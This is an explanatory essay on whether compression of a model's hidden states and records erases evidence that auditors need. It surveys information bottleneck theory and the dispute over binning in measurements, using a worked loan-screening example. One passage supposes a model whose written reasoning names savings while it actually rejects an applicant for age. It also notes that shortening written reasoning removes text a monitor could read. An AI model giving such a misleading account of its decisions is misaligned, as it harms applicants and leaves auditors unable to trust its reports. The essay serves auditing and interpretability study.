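# Does compression of a model's intermediate states erase evidence that auditors need?

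## What would it mean for a model to erase evidence?

A neural network produces its output in stages, and each stage passes a long list of numbers to the next. Some research suggests that networks compress these intermediate results, either during training or while working through a problem, so that detail present at one stage is missing or scrambled at a later one. That would be a problem for auditors, who examine a model's decisions after it has made them, because the intermediate results may be the best evidence of how the model reached them.

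Suppose a lender uses a language model to screen loan applications. One applicant is 58, earns $63,000 a year, has a credit score of 730 and holds $12,000 in savings. The lender has three rules: income of at least $60,000, a credit score of at least 720 and savings of at least $15,000. The model checks the rules in writing, finds that the savings fall short and rejects the application. Six months later the applicant complains, and an auditor has to establish which criterion decided the case. The written reasoning gives savings as the reason, but the savings check may have had no effect on the decision, and the model may have rejected the applicant because of age. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) built test problems much like this one, joining the criteria with ANDs and ORs in a small tree so that they knew the right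 answer at every step.

### Where the evidence sits

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token's position has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state. A 500-token loan file therefore produces 500 × 12 × 768 numbers, about 4.6 million, before the model writes anything, and none of them is labeled with a meaning such as "savings".

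A layer does not replace the hidden state it receives. It computes something from that state and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at a position the residual stream. Two kinds of component write to it: attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that works on one position at a time. So, for each position,

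state after the layer = state before it + attention's output + MLP's output.

Elhage and colleagues point out that information one layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it by computing the same quantity and adding its negative. A model can therefore erase information within a single position. For example, "savings rule not met" might be present in the state after layer 10 but missing from the state after layer 25.

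Attention connects the savings result to the verdict. For every token, each layer computes a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the query as the information a token needs, the key as what it has to offer, and the value as the content it contributes. The layer compares a new token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and mixes their values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. To avoid recomputing old keys and values for each new token, the software stores them in a key-value cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, describes this cache as "write-once per token and read-forever".

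The cache is also very large. Singh puts it at 327,680 bytes per token for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. If the loan file and the model's answer come to 2,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 655 megabytes and the text about ten kilobytes. A lender therefore has a strong reason to save the text and discard the cache, though an auditor with the same model and the saved text can in principle run the model again and regenerate the states.

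A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Each token of it adds a new position, with new hidden states and new cache entries, and leaves those at older positions unchanged. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) proves this for transformers that block every position from attending to later ones. These transformers set the corresponding attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights exactly zero. All other operations in a layer treat each position separately. A new token therefore cannot affect an older position in layer 1, so it cannot affect one in layer 2 or any later layer.

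So an ordinary transformer does not overwrite its earlier hidden states at each step. When the model writes "rejected", the hidden states at the savings line are the same as when it wrote that line. The new positions can vary in how much of the savings result they carry, and in what form. However, an operator short of memory may evict entries from the cache, which Singh calls irreversible, and the software may drop the oldest tokens when a text exceeds the model's maximum length. Some newer designs also overwrite their own state as they reason.

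### Four things called compression

The word "compression" covers several different events in this literature, and an auditor should worry about them to very different degrees.

Compression over training is a change in the network's weights. Researchers compare the same layer early and late in training, and may or may not find that its hidden states hold less information about the input at the later point. Any such compression happens before the model is used on an applicant. It affects what the finished model tends to keep from every loan file, but it erases nothing between the decision and the audit.

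Compression from layer to layer takes place within one run of a finished network. An early layer might hold the figure $12,000 and a deep one only the fact that it is too low. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, study image networks in this sense, asking how well a decoder can rebuild a layer's input from its output. Some of the loss follows from the arithmetic. A common operation called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so that −3 and −7 come out identical and no later step working from that output can separate them. (A transformer's residual stream carries the original state around such operations, so the loss there need not be final.)

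Compression can also refer to a change from one reasoning step to the next, in how hidden states at later tokens represent a finished result, such as savings. Chun and colleagues use the word this way, to describe an intermediate result that becomes easy to separate when the model needs it and harder to separate afterwards. This change is in the new states, since in an ordinary transformer the old ones still exist or can be recreated by rerunning the model.

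The most familiar kind of compression shortens the written record. A developer trains a model to write shorter chains of thought, software replaces a long working history with a summary, or a company keeps only the verdict. This can delete evidence outright. If the only surviving line reads "Rejected: does not meet criteria", an auditor can't recover the lines above it by studying the model's geometry, and can't rerun the model without the original loan file.

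### Information for an unlimited reader and for a real one

All four senses involve "less information", and that phrase has an exact meaning which is often not the one an auditor needs. The mutual information between an input X and a hidden state T is

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X|T) is the uncertainty left over for someone who has seen T. Let b be 1 if the applicant meets the savings rule and 0 if not, and suppose that half of all applicants meet it. Before looking at anything, the auditor is uncertain by one bit. If T settles the question, I(b;T) is 1 bit. If T points to the right answer nine times in ten, whichever answer that is, I(b;T) is about 0.53 bits, and if T has no connection with b it is zero.

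If a network computes T₂ from T₁ alone, T₂ cannot contain more information about the input X than T₁ does. This is the data processing inequality, I(X;T₂) ≤ I(X;T₁). It also applies to a summary written from a log and to an auditor's analysis of a saved state. In a transformer, it applies to the states of all positions taken together but not to a single position, because attention brings in information from other positions. The state at the word "rejected" may well hold more about the applicant after layer 20 than after layer 10. The inequality does not rule out recovering lost information by rerunning the model, because a rerun starts again from the input.

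The trouble with mutual information is that it assumes a reader of unlimited skill. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's measure the messages contain a great deal about the enemy's plans, because a reader with infinite computing power could decrypt them. A reader without it learns nothing. Their remedy is to write the reader into the definition. Choose a set V of predictors that the reader may use, for example all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y|T) be the average surprise, −log₂ of the probability given to the true answer, that the best predictor in V achieves when it sees T, and let H_V(Y) be the same for the best predictor in V that sees nothing. The usable information that T holds about Y is the difference:

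I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can increase it. For example, a reader of plain text has almost no usable information from encrypted messages, but plenty once they are decrypted. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024), a later paper that applies the same measure to datasets, says it is not. They do not disagree about the mathematics. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and it still holds. Usable information is a different quantity, and decryption increases it by making readable what the messages already contained.

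Usable information can also be easier to estimate than mutual information. Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, but Xu and colleagues can bound the error of a usable-information estimate from a finite sample when V is suitably limited. In practice the reader is usually a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen fact from hidden states. A probe's score on examples it wasn't trained on is evidence about usable information for readers like that probe.

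### Two stored bits

A small example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose the network stores the savings result b as two bits. One is k, the outcome of a fair coin toss. The other is c = b XOR k, which is 1 when b and k differ and 0 when they match.

| b (savings rule met?) | k (coin) | c = b XOR k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bit k is a coin toss with no connection to b. The bit c is also useless alone, because it is 1 for half the applicants who meet the rule and for half of those who do not. But anyone who has both bits can work out b with certainty. Each stored bit has 0 bits of mutual information with b, and the pair has 1 bit, which is why *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats XOR as the standard case of information that exists only in a combination.

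Now give the pair to a linear probe, which multiplies each stored bit by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. Write the bits as −1 and +1 for convenience. Flipping the signs of both k and c leaves b as it was, so any pair of weights fits the data exactly as well as the same pair with opposite signs. The error that researchers normally minimise in training such a probe is convex, which means that the average of two equally good settings is at least as good as either. That average is a weight of zero on both bits. The best linear probe thus ignores the hidden state, gives every applicant a probability of 50%, and scores at chance. Its usable information is 0 bits. (One can draw a line by hand that does better, by answering "met" whenever at least one stored bit is 1; it gets three rows of the table right. No straight line gets all four.)

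A nonlinear probe that can multiply the two bits together scores 100%, because k + c − 2kc equals b in every row when the bits are written as 0 and 1 again. If a later layer computed the product kc and stored it as a third number, the linear probe would also score 100%, even though the state would contain nothing new about the applicant.

Suppose instead that the network keeps c and discards k. This is like destroying the key to a one-time pad: nobody can recover b from c, even with unlimited computing power. But the linear probe still scores 50%, as before, so an auditor cannot tell from a failed linear probe alone whether the information is encoded or erased.

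### Absent, hard to read, or unused

When an auditor looks for the savings result in a particular hidden state, there are three outcomes to keep apart.

The information may be absent, as when k is gone. Mutual information is then zero, so a better probe will not help. This is hard to establish by experiment, because a stronger probe might succeed where one failed. A convincing demonstration would have to come from the mechanism, as when ReLU maps two negative numbers to the same zero. Information missing from one state may also still be present elsewhere in the run. For example, the position where the model wrote its verdict may lack a result that the savings line still holds. Information can also be absent without having been erased. If the model rejected the applicant on some other ground and never compared $12,000 with $15,000, there was no savings result to erase.

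The information may be present but hard to read, as with the stored pair. Mutual information is then high, but usable information is low for that reader. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which an encoding is so nonlinear that a limited reader gets little out of it. Spiridonov and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how strong a probe should be. Some want the simplest probe, so that success reflects the hidden state rather than the probe's power, and others want the most powerful, because a weak probe underestimates what is there. For an audit, the choice depends on the question. The auditor wants the strongest probe available when testing whether evidence survives, with checks that the probe is not computing the savings result itself from the applicant's figures. A simple probe is more informative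 about whether the model had the result laid out for its next step. Chun and colleagues use "retention" for what a trained probe can still recover and "readiness" for what is arranged for immediate linear use.

Or the information may be readable but unused. If the hidden state contains b as a plain number but every later layer multiplies it by zero, a linear probe can read b perfectly even though b has no influence on the verdict. Even a perfect probe can't reveal this, because it tests only what can be extracted from the hidden state, not what the rest of the network does with it. To find out, the auditor has to intervene by changing the stored result from "not met" to "met", letting the model continue, and checking whether the rejection turns into an approval. Similarly, a probe will probably find the applicant's age somewhere in the hidden states because the loan file states it, but that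 isn't evidence that the model turned anyone down for being 58.

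## What did the information bottleneck theory claim?

The best-known argument that neural networks discard detail is the information bottleneck theory of deep learning. It grew out of a data compression method unrelated to neural networks. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) asked how to shorten a signal while keeping what matters in it, with recorded speech as one example. A transcript takes up far less space than the sound and keeps every word, but it drops the voice, which someone trying to identify the speaker needs. So which parts of a recording matter depends on what one wants to predict from it.

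### The objective

Their solution was to name the thing to predict, Y, and then look for the representation T of the input X that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits T holds about the input. Smaller totals are better, so this term penalises detail. The second term is subtracted, and it grows with the number of bits T holds about the answer, so more of those bits improve the total. The researcher chooses β, the weight on the second term. An extra bit about the answer improves the total if keeping it adds fewer than β bits about the input.

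In a simplified version of the loan case, four yes-or-no facts describe each applicant: whether they meet the income rule, the credit rule and the savings rule, and whether they are over 50. Each fact is independent and equally likely to be yes or no, so X contains 4 bits. The lender approves only people who meet all three rules, so one applicant in eight succeeds and the uncertainty about the verdict Y is 0.54 bits. The table gives the total for four possible representations, and the lowest number in each of the last three columns marks the preferred representation.

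| What T keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Total at β = 0.5 | Total at β = 2 | Total at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The verdict | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.27 | −0.54 | −53.81 |
| The three rule results | 3 | 0.54 | 2.73 | 1.91 | −51.36 |
| All four facts | 4 | 0.54 | 3.73 | 2.91 | −50.36 |

When β is zero, information about the verdict carries no weight, and the best representation treats every applicant alike. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* that the same holds up to β = 1. T cannot hold more information about the verdict than it holds about the applicant, so for β between 0 and 1 the total can't fall below zero, and a T that holds no information already gives zero. Noisy labels raise the threshold. When Wu and colleagues trained networks on this kind of objective to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with a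 fifth of the labels flipped, the networks did no better than guessing until β passed 3.25.

As β goes to infinity, keeping everything relevant to the answer takes priority over everything else. Tishby and his co-authors describe this as a push toward arbitrarily fine detail. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (Alomrani, 2021) describes the limit more exactly as the minimal sufficient statistic, the representation that keeps all the input's information about the answer and as little else as possible. Detail therefore grows only as far as it helps prediction. In the table, keeping the verdict alone beats keeping all four facts by about 3.5 bits at both β = 2 and β = 100.

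### From compression to deep networks

Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, later applied the idea to neural networks. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) treated each layer's hidden state as a compressed representation, T. In the networks they considered, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so later layers cannot recover information about the answer that an earlier layer loses. A good layer would therefore pass on what predicts the answer and drop the rest.

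They compared layers on the information plane, a graph where each layer is a point with horizontal position I(X;T) and vertical position I(T;Y). The 1999 objective gives a curve on this graph showing the most information about the answer that any representation could have for a given amount of information about the input. A layer to the right of the curve carries unnecessary detail about the input. The 2015 paper sketches the path the authors expected a typical network's layers to follow, but it doesn't measure where any layers fall on the graph.

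They also had a mathematical reason to think that compression would help a network generalise, which means doing well on examples outside its training data. A network sees only n training examples, so an estimate of I(T;Y) from those examples may be too high. The possible error is of the order of

K|Y| / √n,

where |Y| is the number of possible answers and K is the number of different values T can take, roughly 2 to the power I(X;T). Removing one bit about the input halves K, which tightens the bound as much as collecting four times as many examples. Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization". That is stronger than the bound itself, which covers the worst case and leaves open that a network with a poor guarantee will do well anyway.

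In 2015 they saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the best point on the curve, and called for new ones. Two years later, Tishby and his student Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argued that ordinary training already brought networks close to it.

### The 2017 experiment

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a problem with few enough inputs to list them all. Each input was a string of 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 possible inputs, and a synthetic rule labeled each one yes or no. The network in their main plots had hidden layers of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units and a single output. It had 282 connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017). The hidden units used tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

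They trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that batch. Training ran for about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They trained on 5%, 45% or 85% of the patterns and averaged the results over 50 random starting points.

To measure a layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby recorded the activation of each unit for each pattern and sorted these activations into 30 equal bins. Each bin is about 0.067 wide, so 0.95 and 0.99 land in the same one. A pattern's T is its list of bin numbers, one for each unit in the layer. The same pattern always produces the same list, so I(X;T) equals the entropy of the lists. It is 12 bits if all 4,096 patterns have different lists, and 1 bit if half the patterns share one list and the other half share another. They calculated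 I(T;Y) from the labels of the patterns that share each list. They plotted every layer on the information plane and repeated the measurement throughout training.

Early on, the points moved up and to the right as the layers gained information about both the label and the input. At about epoch 350 they turned, then drifted left for the remaining thousands of epochs as the measured information about the input fell. By the end, the layers were close to the theoretical curve. When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers also lost information about the label during the drift, which the two researchers attributed to overfitting. Networks with more hidden layers finished the early stage sooner.

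This is a tiny network on an artificial task, but Quanta Magazine reported that the pair had since seen the same two stages, with a sharper transition between them, in a network with 330,000 connections trained on handwritten digits. Tishby told the magazine, "I'm completely convinced now that this is a general phenomenon."

### Three claims

The theory as people came to know it combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

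**Training has two phases.** Layers first gain information about the label in a short fitting phase, then lose information about the input in a long compression phase. The plots are direct evidence for this descriptive claim, provided the binned measurement is sound.

**The theory claimed that compression causes good generalisation.** The evidence was the 2015 argument about finite samples and the finding that performance on new examples improved during the compression phase. According to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), the theory also claimed that this phase was unique to deep models and helped to explain why they generalise. But performance could have improved during the same epochs as compression without compression being the cause. A network that generalised well without compressing would be a counterexample.

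**The noise of stochastic gradient descent causes compression.** Nothing in the network explicitly encourages compression, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) note in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, so it must have another cause. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked for it in the gradients, the adjustments to the weights computed from each batch. Early in training, the gradients are mostly similar across batches, so their average is large compared with their spread. Once the error is low, the average shrinks and the spread dominates, and the weights wander at random among settings that keep the error low. They argued that this wandering raises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the layer's state is known. Since H(X) is fixed at 12 bits, I(X;T) has to fall. Quanta Magazine illustrates this with a network learning to recognise dogs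 from photographs, some of which have houses in the background. Different batches push the network's association between houses and dogs in different directions, until the network loses it. If this explanation is right, training on the whole dataset at every step should remove the compression, because it removes the batch noise.

Tishby summarized the theory by saying that "the most important part of learning is actually forgetting". It attracted a lot of attention, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote to Tishby that the idea was extremely interesting. Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), still presents the two phases as a finding, although other researchers had challenged the claims by then. Spiridonov and colleagues list later experiments on both sides.

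### What an auditor would lose

If the theory were right, the deep layers of a well-trained network would contain little that an auditor could use beyond the network's decision. In the loan table, the winning representation at β = 2 records only "approved" or "rejected". For a rejected applicant, seven combinations of the three rule results remain possible, and the representation contains no information about age.

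The loss could be worse where the model does discriminate. In the solution that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek derived in 1999, the optimal T depends on an input only through the probability of each answer given that input. Suppose the lender trained its model on past decisions in which loan officers rejected everyone over 50 and everyone with low savings. If one applicant is certain to be rejected because of savings and another because of age, their probabilities are identical. Their optimal representations are therefore identical too, and an auditor who examined them couldn't tell the two cases apart. Rejected alternatives could also be lost. If an early layer computed that the applicant qualified for a smaller loan, but the training target was only the verdict on the loan requested, a later layer would not need to keep that result.

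Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved a general version. They define a nuisance, n, as anything that affects the input but is statistically independent of the answer. If T keeps all the input's information about the answer, then

I(T;n) ≤ I(T;X) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the amount of information in T beyond what predicts the answer. For the representation that keeps only the verdict, this is 0.54 − 0.54 = 0 bits, so it contains no nuisance information. For the full record, it is about 3.5 bits.

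A protected attribute often does not qualify as a nuisance. Older applicants may have more savings, for example, in which case age and verdict are correlated, and even the verdict alone carries some information about age. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, observe that when data are correlated with a sensitive attribute, controlling compression and relevance is not enough to keep that attribute private, so they also require that T have zero mutual information with it. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) also makes removing sensitive attributes an explicit goal. If T met the zero-information requirement, an auditor could not read age from it, but would also have less reason to look for age there, because a verdict computed from T alone would be statistically independent of age.

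What the objective discards also depends on the lender's choice of Y. If the lender trained the model to report the result of each rule along with the verdict, Y would contain 3 bits, and a T that kept everything relevant would have to keep all three rule results. Language models learn to predict the text that comes next, a much broader target than a loan verdict, so far more of the input counts as relevant. (Researchers have since studied the same trade-off in written reasoning, where what gets shorter is text that a monitor could have read.)

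Even if the 2017 result is correct, it concerns compression over the course of training. Training is finished before the model sees any applicant, so this compression deletes nothing from a particular case. The 2017 network also went from 12 digits to a label in a single pass, without reasoning in steps, so the experiment couldn't show whether a language model that has worked out the savings result discards it after using it.

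## Was the compression real or produced by the measurement?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted every activation into one of 30 bins before calculating how much information a layer held. The bins existed only in their analysis, and each layer of the network received the exact activations of the layer before it. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues argued that the compression came largely from this binning, and that none of the theory's three claims holds in general. An earlier version of their paper had started a public argument in 2017, while it was under review.

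### Why the true figure is infinite

Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1, and a unit's activation T is equal to X. From the first binary digit of T, a reader learns which half of the range X lies in, which is one bit of information. Each further digit adds another bit. A real number has endless digits, so the mutual information I(X;T) is infinite. The same is true if T is tanh of X, or any other smooth function that gives different outputs for different inputs, because a reader can undo the function and recover X.

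A layer can lose some information about its input even when the total it holds is infinite. A ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, which erases the differences between them, but it passes positive inputs through unchanged, and those are enough to make the total infinite. An auditor who learned that a layer held infinite information about an applicant would still not know whether it held the savings result.

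The 2017 experiment had only 4,096 possible inputs, so the information could not exceed 12 bits. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that two different inputs to a tanh network produce exactly the same activations only for a vanishingly small set of weights. Except by coincidence, the true information is therefore 12 bits before, during and after training. When they repeated the measurement with finer and finer bins, the curves approached 12 bits.

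To get a figure that changes during training, researchers have to blur the activations, either by sorting them into bins or by calculating as if random noise had been added. The figure then depends on how much they blur. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy write in their review that the binning and noise in the early studies were only part of the measurement model.

### One neuron and thirty bins

Saxe and colleagues showed the effect with a single hidden unit. The input X follows a standard normal distribution, so it averages 0 and lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. The unit multiplies X by a weight w and applies tanh. The analyst then sorts the activation, h = tanh(wX), into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, and calls the bin number T. As in the 2017 experiment, the measured information is the entropy of the bin numbers,

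I(X;T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that an input lands in bin i.

We find pᵢ by converting the bin's edges back into values of X and looking up the normal probability between them. For example, the top bin runs from 14/15 to 1. The inverse of tanh at 14/15 is about 1.68, so an input lands in the top bin if wX is more than 1.68. This happens 4.6% of the time at w = 1 and 49.3% of the time at w = 100, where X only has to exceed 0.0168. Doing this for all 30 bins gives the following figures.

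| Weight w | Where the activations fall | Measured I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% in the six middle bins | 2.64 bits |
| 1 | Spread over all 30 bins, with 2.7% to 4.7% in each | 4.88 bits |
| 100 | 98.7% in the two end bins | 1.15 bits |

Networks usually start training with small weights, which then grow. A tanh unit therefore moves down the table as it trains, and its measured information rises and then falls, much as it does for the layers in the 2017 plots.

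But the unit has lost no information, because at every weight in the table, anyone who has the exact activation can recover the input as X = tanh⁻¹(h)/w. At w = 100, the inputs 0.05 and 0.06 give activations of about 0.99991 and 0.99999. Both fall in the top bin, so the measurement doesn't distinguish them, but the formula still recovers the correct input from each exact activation.

That is true of exact numbers, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(wX) rounds to exactly 1 once wX passes about 9. At w = 100, rounding would affect every input further than 0.09 from zero, or about 93% of them, and would make those on the same side of zero indistinguishable. A weight of 100 is extreme, though. When Saxe and colleagues measured a trained tanh network at full machine precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest layers, near the output, lost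 any information, and only near the very end.

They also tried spacing the bins evenly in wX instead of in tanh(wX), which puts more bins close to −1 and 1, where a tanh unit with large weights has most of its activations. With these bins, the single unit's measured information keeps rising as w grows. In the full tanh network, compression disappeared from most layers, although the network and its training had not changed.

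### Other tests of the three claims

Saxe and colleagues first reran the 2017 experiment with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own code and saw the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which is more common in practice, the measured information about the input rose throughout training. They attributed this difference to the shapes of the functions. Tanh is flat at both ends, so large weights crowd its activations into two bins, whereas ReLU is flat only on the negative side, so its positive activations can keep spreading out. Results for two less common functions fit this explanation: softsign, which flattens at both ends but more gently than tanh, showed modest compression, and softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, showed none.

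The contrast between tanh and ReLU also appeared in a larger network and without binning. The larger network was trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the researchers assumed Gaussian noise instead of using bins. On the original task, the contrast also appeared with an estimator based on the distances between neighboring points.

Saxe and colleagues then studied linear networks, whose units only multiply and add. By assuming a fixed amount of noise, they could calculate the information exactly, so estimation error couldn't explain the results. The networks didn't compress. One generalised well and another overfitted badly, yet the information they held about the input changed in similar ways during training. A tanh network trained on only 30% of the data compressed strongly while it overfitted. Compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

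To test the third claim, that batch noise causes compression, Saxe and colleagues trained tanh networks on the whole dataset at every step. These networks compressed about as much as those trained on batches. Saxe and colleagues also looked for the change that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had linked to compression, in which the gradients' spread across batches becomes larger than their average. They found this change in every network they checked, including those that never compressed.

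The theoretical argument also had a gap. It relied on random wandering making the weights as unpredictable as possible, given a low error. But that is uncertainty about which weights a training run will end up with, while H(X|T) is uncertainty about the inputs to one finished network, whose weights are fixed. There is no general reason why maximizing the first would increase the second.

One result supported a weaker version of the theory. In another linear network, 30 inputs determined the target and 70 were irrelevant to it. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while information about the relevant ones increased. Total information still rose, so a plot of the whole layer showed no compression. The network lost the irrelevant information during fitting, not in a separate phase. Because this measurement also assumed noise of a fixed size, the fall means that the irrelevant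 inputs came to affect the hidden state less. A model trained on a lender's past decisions might likewise come to represent age more weakly if age had no bearing on those decisions, but age would count as relevant if it had influenced them.

### The defenders' reply

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby answered on the public review site OpenReview. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, quote their charge that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". The reply also included a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues then added the noise-based and neighbor-based estimates and again found no compression with ReLU. But another team later applied its own estimator to Saxe and colleagues' ReLU counterexample and saw both phases.

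The complaint about estimation had some merit. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so Saxe and colleagues took the largest activation seen during training and divided the range from zero to that value into 100 equal bins. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) found in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* that the largest activation can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. If one layer peaks at 100 and another never exceeds 0.9, every activation in the second layer falls in the lowest bin, and the measurement can't detect any change there.

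Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bins for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. In a separate estimate, they scaled the assumed noise to the layer's largest activation. They applied both methods to the 2017 task, with 50 random starting points for each type of network.

The results supported both sides. Some ReLU networks compressed, so compression does not require an activation function that is flat at both ends. But the ReLU networks differed only in their random starting weights, and still some compressed before they fitted the data, others only gained information, and others hardly changed. Averaged over all 50, they showed neither phase clearly. Tanh networks compressed the most. L2 regularisation, a common technique that penalises large weights, made ReLU networks compress too and stopped them from overfitting.

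None of this supports the claim that compression explains good performance. Chelombiev and colleagues found no significant correlation between compression and accuracy in the hidden layers. They found one only in the output layer, which turns the network's results into probabilities for the two labels. This is unsurprising because a network that becomes confident gives nearly the same output, close to 0 or 1, for every input with the same label.

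Even with better bins, the true information is still infinite or constant, so an adaptive estimate is still an estimate of something else. Both camps had measured something that changed during training without saying what it was.

### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues gave an answer by putting the noise into the network itself. They added a small random number to the output of every hidden unit, both in training and in use. The information was then finite, and it described the network as it really ran. The noise did little harm when it was small. On 10,000 handwritten digits, a network without noise made about 50 errors, and so did one whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. (At 0.5 there were about 2,200 errors.)

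Their simplest case is a single tanh unit with four possible inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. The first three have one label and the last has the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output and the information is zero. As the weight grows, the outputs move far enough apart to be distinguished despite the noise, and the information can reach 2 bits if the inputs are equally likely. Later the unit pushes the outputs for the three inputs that share a label toward −1. These outputs end up so close together that the noise hides their differences, and the information falls to about 0.81 bits, the amount needed to tell the two labels apart.

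The same thing happened in a noisy version of the 2017 network. In the fifth layer, information rose until epoch 28 as the points for different inputs moved apart. It fell from around epoch 80 as points with the same label gathered into clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that compression is the tightening of these clusters. The 30-bin measurement also detects this tightening, because clustered points occupy fewer bins. So the 2017 plots did show a real change in the network, though not a fall in mutual information. In his thesis, Shwartz-Ziv credits this work with clarifying the geometry of compression.

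The network did not need clustering to perform well either. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the weights from driving the tanh units to their flat ends, the clusters and the compression both disappeared. Accuracy on new examples was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it. With the penalty, the error on new examples stayed low to the end of training, whereas without it the error began to rise at about epoch 3,200.

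*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed the studies that had by then tracked networks on the information plane. Its table lists six studies or pairs of studies that found compression, five that did not, and nine with mixed results. One of the studies that found none, by Shwartz-Ziv himself and a co-author, examined idealised ensembles of infinitely wide networks.

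Much of this disagreement may be only apparent, because the studies measured different things. Geiger gives the example of a layer that holds 512 data points in four clusters, one for each label. If the bins are wide enough to hold a whole cluster but narrow enough to separate the clusters, the measured information about the input is 2 bits. If every point has its own bin, the measurement is 9 bits. If nearly all the points fit in one bin, it is about zero. Geiger concludes that researchers can't compare information planes made with different estimators, even when the axes have the same labels.

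Geiger adds a second geometric cause. A layer's points can shrink toward each other without forming clusters, for instance when a penalty keeps the weights small, and a measurement with fixed bins or fixed noise will register that as compression too. Geiger finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. Researchers still study the geometry for its own sake, and *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which hidden states cluster by class, as one of the most actively studied kinds of geometric compression.

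### Networks with a countable number of states

Another way to avoid the infinite figure is to study networks whose activations can take only a limited number of values. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks that round every activation to one of 256 levels, or 8 bits, before passing it on. They accept that this moves the bins from the analysis into the network. The change matters because the next layer now receives only the rounded values. If two inputs give the same rounded values throughout a layer, no later layer can distinguish them.

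On the 2017 task, averaged over 50 runs, the tanh networks compressed in the last hidden layer and the output layer, while the information in earlier hidden layers barely changed. The ReLU networks compressed only in the output layer. These results only partly support Lorenzen and colleagues' conclusion that the 2017 result was not an artifact of binning. The original measurement showed compression in successive layers, but the exact calculation showed it in only one hidden layer, and in a network with much coarser arithmetic than the original. Their 32-bit networks lost almost no information between layers.

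The width of the network also affected compression. A network for handwritten digits that narrowed to two units showed small compression phases even with ReLU, but its accuracy was only about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and although their activations were also rounded to 8 bits, nearly every image still had its own pattern of activations in the hidden layers.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, went further and restricted each measured unit to two values, 0 and 1. They trained three networks from each of 125 designs, 375 in all, for 3,000 epochs. The tasks were the 2017 problem, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and small color photographs of objects (CIFAR-10).

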